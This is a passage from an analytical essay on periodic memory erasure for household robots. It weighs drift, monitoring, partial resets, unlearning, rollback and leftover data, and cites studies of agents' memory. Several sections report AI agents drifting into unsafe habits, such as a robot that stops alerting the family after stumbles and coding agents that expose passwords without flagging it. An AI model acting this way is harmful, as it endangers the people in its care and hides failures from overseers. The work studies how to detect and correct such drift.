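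The case partly supports the argument for periodic erasure, since a crude reset was available within days, before anyone had fully explained the fault. But Microsoft imposed the reset after people had noticed the odd behaviour, and most users lost very little when a session ended. A family that had spent 90 days teaching a robot about its home would lose much more.

### Was the released state safe for this home?

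The claim that manufacturers test only the released state is nearly true by definition, because a robot spends months in a particular home only after the tests. Microsoft admitted in its post of 21 February that long, intricate chats were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) examined 22 studies of attacks on AI agents and 11 security benchmarks, and found less coverage of threats that persist or develop over a long time. They studied deliberate attacks, but a test that ends after one task would also miss drift.

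The manufacturer tested the robot in general, but never in this home. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, give the example of a robot asked to move a desk lamp. The robot has experience with both lamps and glassware, but the lamp's cord has snagged on a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm could avoid hitting anything and still drag the pitcher to the floor. They argue that passing a safety check shows only that an action satisfied one version of a rule, on the evidence available at that moment.

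They also cite trials of a four-legged robot that used camera images to work out where it should not go. In 30 trials, the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place, rather than from crossing a correctly placed one. If that pattern holds for household robots, their safety depends partly on knowledge of the home. A newly reset robot would behave as it did in the factory's tests, but it would have no information about the nut allergy, the grandmother's poor balance or the people who use the stairs. It could be more dangerous than a robot that has drifted a little but still has that information.

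Erasing a robot's memory also doesn't change the physical state of the house. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that wipes up spilled paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. If a scheduled reset runs that night, the robot will have no record of the paint in the morning. The folded cloth looks clean, so the robot could use it when someone asks it to wipe a pale chair. Tsai and colleagues propose that a restriction such as "don't use this cloth" should stay in force until the robot has checked that the same cloth is clean, or until someone with authority lifts the restriction. A scheduled reset lifts every such restriction without any check.

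A defender of erasure has two good replies. First, every robot of the same model shares the faults of the released state, so the manufacturer can find a fault once and correct it in all of them. Drift, by contrast, differs from home to home, and nobody outside the household may ever notice it. Second, the reset could preserve a short, protected list of safety facts, including the allergy and any restrictions still in force.

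The protected list answers most of the objection, but it means that a reset no longer returns the robot to the exact state the manufacturer tested. The tests would therefore have to include robots with such lists, which seems feasible for a page of checked facts and much harder for months of free-form notes. The premise still supports returning learned rules and changed weights to a tested version, but it gives no reason to delete the fact that a child is allergic to nuts.

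### Can monitoring catch drift in time?

The people in the house are bad at noticing some kinds of drift. In the example household, the robot fails to send alerts, and a parent can't easily tell when one is missing.

The robot may not notice either. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 20 routine jobs for which each agent had earlier written itself a note. Following the note carelessly would expose passwords. The researchers then padded the agents' memory with up to 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words) of harmless, unrelated records. The agents exposed passwords more often as the padding grew, in all seven combinations of model and software platform. None of them flagged its actions as unsafe.

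Separate monitoring software has to work out which memory caused the problem. *DriftGuard* (2026) explains that this is hard because several related memories are usually retrieved together, and one that looks suspicious may have had no effect. The reliable method is to neutralise one memory, run the same task again and see whether the behaviour changes. Testing every retrieved memory this way takes too long when a person is waiting, let alone when a robot is in the middle of a physical task.

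But a monitor can be useful without identifying the cause. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built one for office assistants that checks retrieved memories before the assistant answers. It looks for mismatches between the people and details in the request and those in each memory, such as a memory of one patient's treatment retrieved for a question about another. It caught 97% of the harmful cases in a simulated medical practice and 98% in a simulated university registrar's office. The published scores also imply roughly one false alarm for every correct warning in the medical practice, and about three for every two in the registrar's office. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of warnings in a home where harmful memories were rarer.

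The harm from a false alarm depends on what the robot does after a warning. A false alarm wastes a few seconds if the robot ignores the doubtful memory for one task or asks a parent. It does much more harm if the robot freezes halfway down the stairs with a laundry basket or erases everything.

Some errors are easier to catch because the robot can go and look. *GLOVE* (2026) describes a test in which a small wheeled robot learned where a blue block stood in a cardboard maze, and researchers then swapped the block with a green one. The system found and corrected the outdated memory by checking the stored location against the camera, and small shifts in the block's position did not cause errors. This method suits facts about objects, but it would not expose the rule about stumbles, because a camera cannot show when a family should receive an alert.

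For a rule like that, the manufacturer could test the memory itself. Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured drift by giving the same fixed requests to successive copies of an agent's memory, without the test changing the memory. A robot's software could similarly run a copy of the day's memory through a few hundred simulated situations every night. In one, an elderly woman might stumble, hit her head and say she is fine, and the robot would fail if it stayed silent. Such a test finds only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and the real robot may act differently from the simulated one.

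Scheduled erasure's advantage over monitoring is that it can remove a harmful habit nobody foresaw. But it is not obviously faster. A fault that begins at a random point in a 90-day cycle lasts 45 days on average before the reset. The rule about stumbles appeared around day 60, so it could have caused harm for about a month. To bring the average down to a week, the family would have to reset the robot every two weeks. The weakness of monitoring therefore supports erasure only as a backstop, with frequent tests as the main safeguard.

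### Four different reasons to erase

People who want robots to forget may be trying to solve quite different problems, and a reset that solves one can leave the others unsolved.

The five-premise argument is about unwanted behaviour. The memories that lead to it may be accurate, as the record of two dismissed alerts was. The reset therefore has to include the rules, summaries or weights that produce the behaviour, and it is best done when a test fails. A fixed schedule makes sense mainly for faults that the tests don't cover.

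When a robot's memory is corrupted, the record is wrong and the robot follows it competently. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers interrupted two robot-control models and replaced their memory with that of a run with the opposite target. All 48 runs of each model then went for the wrong target. When given a copy of their own memory instead, the models succeeded in 48 and 47 of 48 runs. Restoring a good copy after a deliberate fault also brought back successful behaviour, whereas a cleared memory started again from whatever the robot saw after the fault. This favours repair or rollback as soon as someone finds the damage. For facts that have merely gone out of date, the right time to act is when the world changes. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes a system whose advice about a scene expires once the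 scene no longer matches, and warns that dropping records too early loses information the robot may still need.

Privacy calls for earlier and more thorough deletion. The essay from Western Sydney University describes a hypothetical household robot that sees someone smoke a secret cigarette after promising their spouse to quit. The smoker would want the recording and any server copy deleted that day, not in three months, but would have no reason to want the floor plan erased. Menik and Jayalath note that how long a companion robot should keep what it observes is still an open research question, and they list other protections alongside time limits, such as collecting less data and processing it on the robot. Deleting a recording for privacy may do nothing to correct drift.

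Emotional dependence is the weakest reason for a scheduled wipe. If the grandmother has come to rely on the robot for company, erasing its memory does not remove her attachment to it, and she might experience the change as a bereavement. Microsoft's safeguards for Copilot are instead aimed at the user, with reminders to take a break after long use and regular notices that the AI is not human. If a family wants the robot to be less of a confidant, it would make more sense to change the stored conversations and manner of speaking gradually, at a time agreed with her, and to leave the allergy record and the map unchanged.

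### A robot that never learns

If learning in the home causes the danger, a manufacturer could sell a robot that never learns there. This would remove the need for a reset schedule, and some evidence supports it. In office simulations by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, assistants with memory consistently broke more safety rules than an assistant without any. In designs that searched far back in their records, memory caused violations in about 30% to 50% of test requests after long use. The rate stayed at about 10% to 20% in a design that relied on recent records. The tests used requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run, so the rates in ordinary use would be lower.

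These figures include the harm that memory causes but not the harm it prevents. A robot without memory would never learn to ignore a stumble, but it would pack a child's lunch with no record of the child's allergy. It would also do chores slowly. Wang and Srivastava point out that a robot doing chores has to know where things are, which depends on who lives in the home and what they are doing. In their simulated homes, access to past sightings helped the robot search.

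"Never learns" can also mean that the manufacturer freezes the weights but lets the robot keep notes. This prevents drift in the weights but not most of the failures seen in software agents, because those came from stored text. A stricter version would let only people write the notes. The parents would enter the allergy, the stairs and the rule for alerts, and the robot would read them before every task, much as Anderson's agents read their policy file. This would have prevented the note "stay silent when she says she is fine", since no person would have entered it.

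This is probably the strongest alternative to periodic erasure, but it suits an office better than a home. Anderson's agents can consult an up-to-date list of every open issue. A home has no comparable list of where the scissors are, and the family would soon tire of keeping one. A sensible compromise would let the robot record the locations of objects on its own, where a mistake means a wasted trip, but require a person's approval for any rule that affects safety.

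A robot designed to rely on memory may even perform worse when that memory is repeatedly erased than a robot built without it. *DRAM* (2026) tested a robot-control model with a built-in memory on ten simulated handling tasks. The model succeeded in 99.0% of runs when it kept its memory throughout a task, but in only about 73% to 76% when researchers cleared the memory every 8, 32 or 128 camera frames. A similar model built without this memory succeeded in 96.0%. These resets happened mid-task, so the results don't show how a quarterly reset would affect performance.

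### The careless resident and the forgetful carer

A robot might spend three months with a man who leaves pans on a lit stove, props the stair gate open and tells the robot to stop nagging him. If he moves out and a couple with a toddler move in, this looks like an ideal case for erasure. The couple can't know everything the robot learned from him, and a few good examples may not outweigh the bad ones. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that even when only a small share of an agent's remembered preferences were biased, its use of software tools could degrade almost as much as with a full set of biased ones.

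The thought experiment supports resetting the robot when the man leaves rather than on a fixed schedule. Had he stayed, a quarterly wipe would have achieved little, because he would have taught the robot the same habits again. It might even have made him less safe. From the same evenings in the kitchen, the robot could learn that a pan on a lit stove is normal, or that it should check the stove after he cooks. A wipe would erase the second lesson, which he needs, along with the first.

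Most families would hesitate to leave the grandmother with a human carer who was skilled and kind but lost all memory of the household on the first of every month. Yet hospitals hand patients to a new nurse at every shift, and this mostly works because the nurse reads the chart. A carer with good notes might also do well. She might notice that the grandmother had grown unsteady, when someone who saw her every day had got used to it. The chance of noticing such changes is the best argument for periodic erasure, but human institutions get the same benefit by rotating staff and having supervisors look in, without erasing anyone's memory.

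The notebook can also fail. Suppose that in March the carer wrote "don't bother the family about stumbles". In April she no longer remembers the hand on the counter or the parent already in the room, and has only the note to go by. A reset that clears the robot's event log but keeps its rules would put the robot in the same position. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such memories "silently authoritative", because software later treats a passing exchange as established knowledge. It recommends separate controls on what a system may write, keep, retrieve and delete. For the carer, that would mean a parent reading the notebook before the end of the month, while she can still explain what she meant.

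## Whether a reset restores the original behaviour

The argument for periodic erasure relies on the assumption that a reset returns the robot to the state its manufacturer tested, which is true almost by definition for some robots but false for others.

### When all the learning is in files

Suppose a robot stores everything it learns at home in external memory, leaving its weights unchanged. Its next action, y = π(θ, M, x), depends on its weights θ, its stored memory M and the current situation x, such as a request and a camera image. On delivery, the weights are θ₀ and the memory is M₀, which may be empty. By day 90, the memory has become M₉₀. A complete wipe restores M₀, and the weights are still θ₀, so the robot responds to any situation as it would have on its first day, apart from the random variation that most models show.

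The difficulty is making the wipe complete. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of software agents that keep information between tasks, lists the places where a deleted fact may survive: raw logs, summaries, search indexes, saved prompts, memories shared with other agents, and written skills. It also describes a repair method that removes everything the software derived from a deleted record, then restores only what the software can justify without that record. This method requires links from each summary to its sources, which ordinary summarising often destroys. A full wipe doesn't need those links, but the manufacturer must have a correct list of every place the robot stores information.

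*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that save a model's internal calculations about earlier text, sometimes to disk, so that the model can reuse them. This cache is easy to leave off a list of a robot's memory stores. It can influence the model much as a note does, but people can't easily read or edit it. If a reset deleted every text file but kept the cache, the robot would still be using some of its old memory.

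A reset can also restore too much. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that a robot's joints wear, so its stored description of its own body has to be updated. If a factory reset restored the original description, the robot would plan movements for a new arm while using a worn one. It should therefore recalibrate after a reset, before it carries anything hot.

### When a reset misses the memory

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested a reset that restored an agent's instructions but not its memory. Tallam divides an agent into five layers:

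1. Pretraining gives the model its general abilities.
2. Post-training alignment shapes its usual conduct, including what it refuses to do.
3. The self-narrative is a text that describes how the agent should behave, and the software loads it every time.
4. Memory holds what the agent has stored from earlier interactions.
5. Weight-level adaptation changes the model itself in response to the agent's experience.

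People can easily read and restore the self-narrative. They can also read the memory, but they can't tell how strongly it will influence later decisions. Changes to the weights are the hardest to inspect. Tallam worries that someone will restore the self-narrative and assume that this has also restored the original behaviour.

Hysteresis is the persistence of an effect after its cause has gone. Tallam measures it with a ratio:

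H = D(x₀, R(x₁)) / (D(x₀, x₁) + ε)

Here x₀ is the agent's original state, x₁ is its state after drifting, and R(x₁) is its state after a partial reset. D measures the distance between two states by adding the differences in all five layers, with more weight on the layers that matter most for safety. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. A ratio of 0 means the reset undid all the drift, and a ratio near 1 means it undid almost none.

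In the experiment, the agent's original self-description included instructions to answer carefully and acknowledge uncertainty. An edited version called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. In some conditions the agent also built up memories from users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then gave it five ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment, and had another language model score the answers.

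| Condition | Self-description | Stored memories | Strength of the edited style | Match with the current self-description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

If we use the style score in place of the full distance D, the ratio is (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, so about two thirds of the shift remained after the original self-description was restored. The same calculation gives 0.94 for thoroughness, which fell from 7.0 to 3.8 and recovered only to 4.0.

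Tallam left the memory in place, so this result shows only that a partial reset failed. Tallam notes that restoring the self-description and clearing the memory would give the model exactly the same input as in the control. The drift would then be zero, or close to zero for a model whose answers vary by chance.

The experiment was also small. It used five tasks, and models from a single family both produced and judged the answers. Tallam followed it with a pilot on small models from two companies, which used ten tasks and measured how far the answers shifted in meaning instead of using a judge. The ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. However, editing the self-description without adding any memory moved the answers about as far from the control as the reverted condition did. The pilot therefore can't separate the lasting influence of memory from the effect of putting any extra text in front of the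 model.

A family could easily make the same partial repair. The parents might rewrite the robot's general instructions to say that it must take falls seriously, and see the correct instructions on the screen. But if the rule about stumbles and the summary it was based on remained in memory, the robot might still stay silent.

### When the weights have changed

If training at home has changed the robot's weights from θ₀ to θ₉₀, wiping its memory leaves it acting on π(θ₉₀, M₀, x). Neither the manufacturer nor the family has seen the robot run with that combination of weights and memory. It could behave worse than it did before the reset, for example if the weights had adapted to notes that have now been deleted.

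If household learning changes the robot's main weights, restoring the original behaviour requires a saved copy of them. The manufacturer should have the original weights, θ₀, since it shipped the same file with every robot. A checkpoint from day 59 exists only if somebody saved one, and a model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision. A design that needs less storage puts household learning into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the main model. Deleting the adapter restores θ₀ exactly, as long as nobody has merged the adapter into the main weights.

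If a robot learns by changing its model's weights, a reset cannot easily restore the original behaviour without a saved checkpoint or a separate adapter, because the weights don't store what it learned as individual entries that can be deleted. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that repeated retraining lacks reliable ways to undo errors.

Resetting a robot doesn't change a shared model on the manufacturer's servers. If thousands of families dismissed alerts in the same way and the manufacturer trained its next model on their recordings, the model could learn the habit, and a reset that installed the latest version would bring the habit back.

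### Can unlearning remove a single lesson?

Unlearning is meant to be a more precise repair that removes one bad lesson and keeps the rest of the robot's training. The best test so far on physical robots is in Li, Zhang and colleagues' *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026). They trained robot arms on 130 demonstrations of moving a cup. In 30 of these, the person steering the arm released the cup in the wrong place and knocked things over. They then tried to remove the influence of those 30 from the trained models, and compared the results with models retrained on the 100 good demonstrations.

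The trials used ACT, a small model trained from scratch, and π0.5, a larger general-purpose robot model adapted to the task. People scored videos of the trials without knowing which version they were watching.

| Version of the model | Successes in 20 trials, ACT | Successes in 20 trials, π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on all 130 demonstrations | 5 | 2 |
| Retrained without the 30 bad ones | 20 | 19 |
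| Edited towards the right action where the bad ones went wrong | 18 | 17 |
| Given further training on the good ones | 9 | 18 |
| Trained to reproduce the bad ones less well | 7 | 8 |

In how the robot handled the cup, the targeted edit nearly matched retraining. Li and colleagues also ran a membership test, which checks whether a model fits the removed demonstrations better than similar ones it never saw. A score of 1 means the test separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The edited ACT model scored 1.000, the same as before the edit, while retrained models averaged 0.639. The edit had corrected the short stretch in which the arm went wrong, about 9% of each bad demonstration, and left the model's memory of the rest largely intact.

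The edited model also moved the arm differently from a retrained model. At the point where the good and bad demonstrations diverged, the edit had brought the arm's actions only a quarter of the way to the retrained model's.

Training ACT to reproduce the bad demonstrations less well could lower the membership score to the retrained level. But it also moved the arm's behaviour further from a retrained model's and made the model worse at those demonstrations than one that had never seen them, which an auditor could take as a sign of tampering. On two more copies of the faulty model, the same procedure left traces that the test still detected.

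To judge behaviour and traces together, Li and colleagues trained 19 models without the bad demonstrations and measured how much they differed from one another. Every edited ACT model they checked was further from the group than any of the 19. This method can show that a deletion failed, but it can't prove that one succeeded.

Trials on the robot can't prove that a reset has restored the original behaviour either. The faulty π0.5 model failed 18 times out of 20 but succeeded from two of the cup's starting positions. A tester who used only those positions would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, a parent who staged one stumble in the kitchen and received an alert would have learned little about whether the robot would send one for a stumble on the stairs.

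How much the leftover traces matter depends on why the family wanted the lesson removed. Succeeding 18 times out of 20 is a large improvement if they wanted the robot to stop knocking things over, but the edit failed if they wanted it to lose all trace of a recording.

A reset is harder in larger robot models because an unwanted behaviour can be stored in several parts at once. In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) edited a model that turns images and instructions into movements. After they edited only the part that processes images, the model still behaved unsafely in 12% of tests designed to bring out the unwanted behaviour. The rate was 8% after they edited only the language part, and 5% after they edited both parts and the link between them. A cruder method also reached 5%, but the model completed only 40% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 78% after the more selective edit.

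Some of the unwanted behaviour returned when Ranjan and Polyzou compressed the edited models, as manufacturers often do to fit a model onto a robot's onboard computer. Under the strongest compression, the unsafe rate rose from 5% to 8% with their method and from 5% to 16% with the cruder one. Any check should therefore use the compressed model that will run in the home. They tested on benchmarks, not on physical robots, and they say their method does not certify erasure.

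*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) has a similar aim, a lasting change to the weights that stops a recurring fault without correcting the robot's output each time. Even if such edits work well, someone still has to verify them. According to Ding and colleagues, the result of unlearning can depend on the order of a model's training stages, which most systems don't record. They also say that a dishonest provider can keep the data's influence and still pass a check. For one family's robot, reinstalling a known set of weights is easier to verify, because a technician can compare the installed weights with the known copy number by number.

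### Undoing what the robot has already done

Rollback is rare even in software agents. Ding and colleagues found only 27 works out of 435 that offered any way to roll back decisions based on stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after memory had become corrupted, or what resources it required. The survey doesn't cover every work, but Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, so the low number is probably not due to where they looked.

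The 27 also cover different abilities. Some systems can restore stored information, such as a deleted note. Others can deal with a task that stopped halfway, such as a wet load that a household robot might leave in the washing machine. The fewest systems can reverse an effect outside the software, such as a payment. If a robot has ordered groceries, restoring its notes to an earlier version does not cancel the order.

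A restored agent may repeat an action it has already taken. Ding and colleagues describe agents that returned to a checkpoint and sent a slightly different version of an earlier request, which the receiving service treated as new. This could cause a payment to be sent twice. The agent might also regain a permission it had already used up.

Suppose the robot in the example household hands the grandmother her tablets at eight in the morning, and a parent restores the previous night's checkpoint at nine. The robot now has no record of giving her the tablets and may offer them again. Ding and colleagues report a remedy for software agents, which is to keep a record of irreversible actions and check it after a restore so that the agent does not repeat them. A robot would have to store that record where the rollback does not erase it.

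### What stays behind after a factory reset

Forensic researchers have looked for leftover data on simpler home devices, mostly smart speakers. Northeastern University's *Echo Dots Store a Wealth of Data* reports that 61% of 86 used devices, bought on eBay and at flea markets over 16 months, had not been reset. A researcher at the security company Rapid7 (2025) took apart ten second-hand Echo devices and found that four were still set up for their former owners and held the names and passwords of the owners' home Wi-Fi networks.

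Resetting a smart speaker did not reliably erase its previous owner's data. In *Amazon Echo Dot or the Reverberating Secrets of IoT Devices*, Giese and Noubir showed that someone who bought a used speaker could recover that owner's Wi-Fi passwords and location. In a passage quoted by Slashdot, they say that all previous passwords and access tokens stay in the speaker's flash memory even after a factory reset.

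A device with flash memory usually writes the new version of a file to a different block and marks the old block as invalid, rather than overwriting it. Ahn and Lee (2022) explain in *Security of IoT Device* that the original data can remain in the old block after the user deletes the file. If the device encrypts its storage, a reset can make the remaining data unreadable by destroying the key.

In the Tom's Guide article *Giving Away a Smart Home Device?*, Giese says that many robot vacuums have no user interface, so owners can't see what is stored on them, and that a factory reset often leaves traces. Buyers of refurbished robots should also be careful. *In Search of Lost Data* (2025) concludes that nobody can safely assume a second-hand storage device is free of earlier data.

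Data in an invalid block threatens the family's privacy but does not affect the robot's behaviour, because the software no longer reads it. Data that the software can still read could affect behaviour. Schmalbach's *A Factory Reset Left the Previous Owner's GPS Coordinates on a Kasa Camera* describes a July 2026 test by the security researcher Christopher Childress. After a factory reset, an indoor camera still gave its former owner's exact coordinates, without a password, to anyone who connected to it in set-up mode. Childress tested only one unit, but if a reset can miss a location that the software still uses, it could also miss a household rule.

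Records in the cloud can affect behaviour too. Onik, Alsmadi and colleagues (*So fresh so clean*, 2024) retrieved a Roomba vacuum's complete cleaning history and navigation data through authenticated access to its maker's servers, without connecting to the vacuum itself. They used the data to draw maps of the rooms it had cleaned. If a household robot signs in to the same account after a reset and downloads its old data, the rule about stumbles could return within minutes.

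### Learning the same fault again

Like the careless resident, the family would go on teaching the robot after a perfect reset, and it could learn to ignore stumbles again.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that retraining a robot from scratch can reliably reproduce a fault if the bad examples are still in the training data. In a simulated task, a robot had to push a T-shaped block onto a target, and 80 of its 286 demonstrations aimed at a mirror image of the target. The researchers trained three models from scratch on the full set. All three did worse than all five models trained on only the correct demonstrations, by an average of almost 15 percentage points. A robot's experiences in a household are less repeatable than a fixed set of demonstrations, so the rule about stumbles might take longer to return, or might not return at all.

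Suppose the rule returns 60 days after each reset, and the family resets the robot every 90 days. The robot will then ignore some stumbles for 30 days in every 90. If the grandmother becomes frailer and stumbles more often, the rule might return after 30 days, and the robot would be unreliable two thirds of the time.

Preventing this requires changing something besides the robot's memory. The parents could give a reason when they dismiss an alert, such as "I was standing next to her". Requiring a person's approval for new safety rules would also help, and so would a protected-list instruction to send an alert after every stumble.

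A record of the fault needs to be kept outside the robot, because a complete wipe removes both the bad rule and the evidence that the robot had it. Without a record, the next person to investigate a missed alert may treat it as a new problem. A dated note, even on paper, would show that the fault had happened before.

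## What is lost when a robot forgets

A household robot can easily relearn some of what it loses in a full reset. The robot in the example household will find the plates again when it opens the right cupboard, but nothing in the kitchen shows that the child can't eat nuts. How serious the loss is therefore depends on both how much the robot forgets and how quickly and safely it can relearn it.

### Finding things when a routine returns

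Wang and Srivastava measured this loss most directly, using simulated homes. In a longer version of their experiment, the resident who had been ill recovered and fell ill again eight days later, and nobody told the robot about either illness. Each home had two or three residents, eight or nine rooms and between 76 and 104 objects. Several times a day the robot had to find an object, and it could look in up to three rooms.

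The researchers compared five kinds of memory. The simplest, "last-seen", uses no language model. For each object, it lists every room where the robot has seen it, newest first, and the robot searches the rooms in that order. In two other designs, a language model writes summaries every night, and the robot uses only those summaries. The "claim store" attaches to each note a condition under which it should hold. In the "playbook", the model also merges and rewrites its notes after reviewing the day's searches. In the last two designs, the model reads the list of past sightings directly, in one case with its own notes and in the other without.

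The table's accuracy figures come from ten homes over 31 days, and the drops come from three homes over 50 days. The drops are the percentage-point falls in first-room accuracy for objects that changed rooms, on the first day of each illness compared with the four days before.

| Memory | Right room first | Found within three rooms | Drop at first illness | Drop at second illness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
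| Past sightings and notes | 85.6% | 96.6% | 57 | 29 |
| Past sightings, read by a model | 85.2% | 95.9% | 47 | 25 |
| Last-seen list | 82.1% | 95.0% | 59 | 31 |
| Claim store (summaries only) | 77.0% | 86.9% | 51 | 48 |
| Playbook (summaries only) | 76.0% | 85.3% | 66 | 63 |

The summaries still helped. When the researchers stopped the robot from reading its claim store, first-room accuracy fell by 23.5 points, to roughly 54%. That drop is probably the best available estimate of what a robot loses in ordinary searching if someone permanently erases its notes.

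The plain list did better than either kind of summary in every home, partly because the robot updated it after every room it opened, while the language model revised its summaries only at night. When the robot also updated the list only at night, the list was no more accurate than the claim store.

The difference between the two illnesses matters more for resets. Suppose the robot looks for the resident's glass on the first morning of the second illness. It first tries the kitchen, where it saw the glass yesterday. It then tries the bedroom, which is next on its list because it saw the glass there during the first illness, and finds it. The bedroom then moves to the top of the list for the rest of the day. The old sighting helps as a second guess, which may be why the version that updated only at night showed no improvement at the second illness.

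Wang and Srivastava then replayed the 50 days but deleted each sighting from the first illness as it arrived. With the last-seen list, the drop at the second illness grew from 31 points to 61, about the same as the drop at the first. The two designs that use a language model to read past sightings lost part of their gain. Their drops grew from 25 to 33 points without notes and from 29 to 45 with them.

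A scheduled reset has much the same effect as this deletion. If a family wipes its robot every 90 days and someone catches flu once a year, the robot will respond to each bout of flu as if it were the first. The same goes for a school holiday or a visit from a relative who uses a wheelchair. Storage is no reason to discard the records, since the sightings took up less than 75 kilobytes a day, or about 27 megabytes a year.

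The evidence from the second illness is thin, however. It rests on three homes, with 4 to 11 relevant questions per home on the first day of that illness. The homes were simulated, the robot recognised every object perfectly, and the researchers tested one language model and one kind of disruption. The robot also relearned quickly. It often saw a moved object in its new place within hours, and all the designs recovered during the first illness. For most objects, then, forgetting means a few days of slower searching, which is a nuisance for a mug but more serious for an inhaler.

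### Understanding what people mean

A robot also needs memory to understand requests such as "bring my favourite cup". Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, built a test of this called MEMENTO. A simulated four-legged robot with an arm tidies and fetches things in 12 homes. In the first stage, the instruction describes the object and explains its personal meaning, so the robot can succeed without memory. In the second, the task and home are the same, but the instruction mentions only the personal meaning. The researchers placed similar objects nearby, such as a red cup beside the favourite blue one, so that the robot couldn't succeed by fetching the only cup in the room.

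The robot often picked one of the two similar objects at random when it couldn't access its earlier experience. It did better with access but still made many mistakes. The table shows the share of tasks it completed.

| Language model | Full instruction | Needs one memory | Needs two memories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
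| Qwen-2.5-72B | 91.0% | 67.2% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |

The models were fairly good at recalling which object was special to someone. They had much more trouble with routines, which involve several objects and places. Sometimes a model ignored a person's stored routine for setting the breakfast table and set out an ordinary breakfast. Performance also fell as the software retrieved more memories at once, because irrelevant ones distracted the models.

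These models are from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the researchers made sure that the five memories the robot retrieved always included the right one, which can't be guaranteed in a real home. An owner loses less by erasing a robot's memories if the robot makes poor use of them, so owners should lose more from a reset as models improve.

Kwon and colleagues also tested which part of a memory was useful. GPT-4o completed 83.3% of tasks when it could read either a full record of the robot's actions or a summary of them, but 50.0% when it had only the person's original words. A reset that kept what people had told the robot but cleared its activity log could therefore lose much of the memory's benefit.

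Memory can also save people from hearing the same thing twice. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a list of what each person already understands about a robot, such as that it can't reach everything on the table. The system estimates the probability that the person still remembers a fact as P = e^(−λt), where t is the time since the robot explained it and λ sets how fast the person forgets. It uses this estimate to shorten its next explanation.

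In the best version, explanations of familiar topics were 39% shorter after a week and 26% shorter after a month, while explanations of new topics were hardly shorter. The researchers used invented conversations with a kitchen robot and a hospital robot, so they did not test whether people preferred the shorter explanations. After a reset, the robot would go back to explaining everything in full, which would be tedious for the family but do little harm.

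### Being remembered

People may also like a robot more if it remembers them. In an early experiment at Disney Research, Leite, Pereira and Lehman tested this with 67 children aged four to ten (*Persistent Memory in Repeated Child-Robot Conversations*, 2017). Each child talked with a robot called PIPER four times during a play session of about an hour, with other games in between. A hidden operator interpreted what the children said, and software chose PIPER's replies.

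For one group of children, PIPER remembered nothing between conversations and had to ask which game the child had just played. For a second group, it referred to earlier conversations. For a third, it also offered opinions that matched the child's, based on ratings the child had given after each game. Children aged seven and over tended to respond more warmly to a PIPER that remembered, while younger children tended to prefer the forgetful one. The researchers suggest that younger children may be more used to simple questions and answers, or may not have noticed the references to earlier conversations.

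In the last conversation, PIPER guessed the favourite activity of each child in the third group from all of that child's ratings. Children of all ages seemed to enjoy this. Those in the third group showed pleasure in 36% of the moments the researchers compared, against 16% in the second group, where PIPER remembered the earlier talks but made no guess. In the third group, 16 children picked PIPER as the smartest of three robots and 6 picked another. Among children whose PIPER had no memory, 9 picked it and 13 picked another. The groups were so small that chance could explain this difference in picks, and an hour of play can't show how children feel about a robot after a year.

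*Persistent Memory in Repeated Child-Robot Conversations* also cites an experiment in which students learned more from an artificial tutor that referred to their previous session, but liked it less.

Newer studies mostly find that adults respond well to robots that remember them. In *Not Forgotten*, Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) showed 43 people, mostly students, two videos of a humanoid robot head. The robot gave generic answers in one video and, in the other, used details the viewer had supplied a week earlier, such as suggesting ramen to a viewer who had named it as a comfort food. On a seven-point scale, ratings of trustworthiness rose from 3.21 to 4.09 with memory, and ratings of warmth rose from 3.07 to 3.91. The robot seemed no creepier. Yet only 27 of the 43 preferred the version with memory overall, which could be chance. The details were also harmless, and viewers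 might have felt differently if the robot had brought up a medical problem.

There is a little evidence from homes. *Factors Influencing Conversational Engagement in Robot-Delivered Individual Cognitive Stimulation Therapy* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) describes a study that placed a therapy robot with eight people with dementia for a week. The participants gave longer answers and talked more about themselves when the robot's prompts were personal instead of generic. This benefit probably depends little on whether the robot learned the personal details or a relative typed them in, so a family could restore some of it after a reset.

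*MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026) describes a voice companion for older adults that was first designed to prompt reminiscence. The people who helped design it steered it towards remembering them, and they can inspect and correct what it keeps. The paper also cites research on CareCall, another conversational system, whose long-term memory made people feel more familiar with it and confide in it more, but raised privacy concerns, particularly about chronic illness.

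None of these studies compared robots with and without memory in the same homes over several months. The evidence that people like to be remembered comes from an hour of play, two videos and a week of therapy. The grandmother would probably miss being known after a reset, but nobody has measured how much.

### Safety facts the robot cannot see

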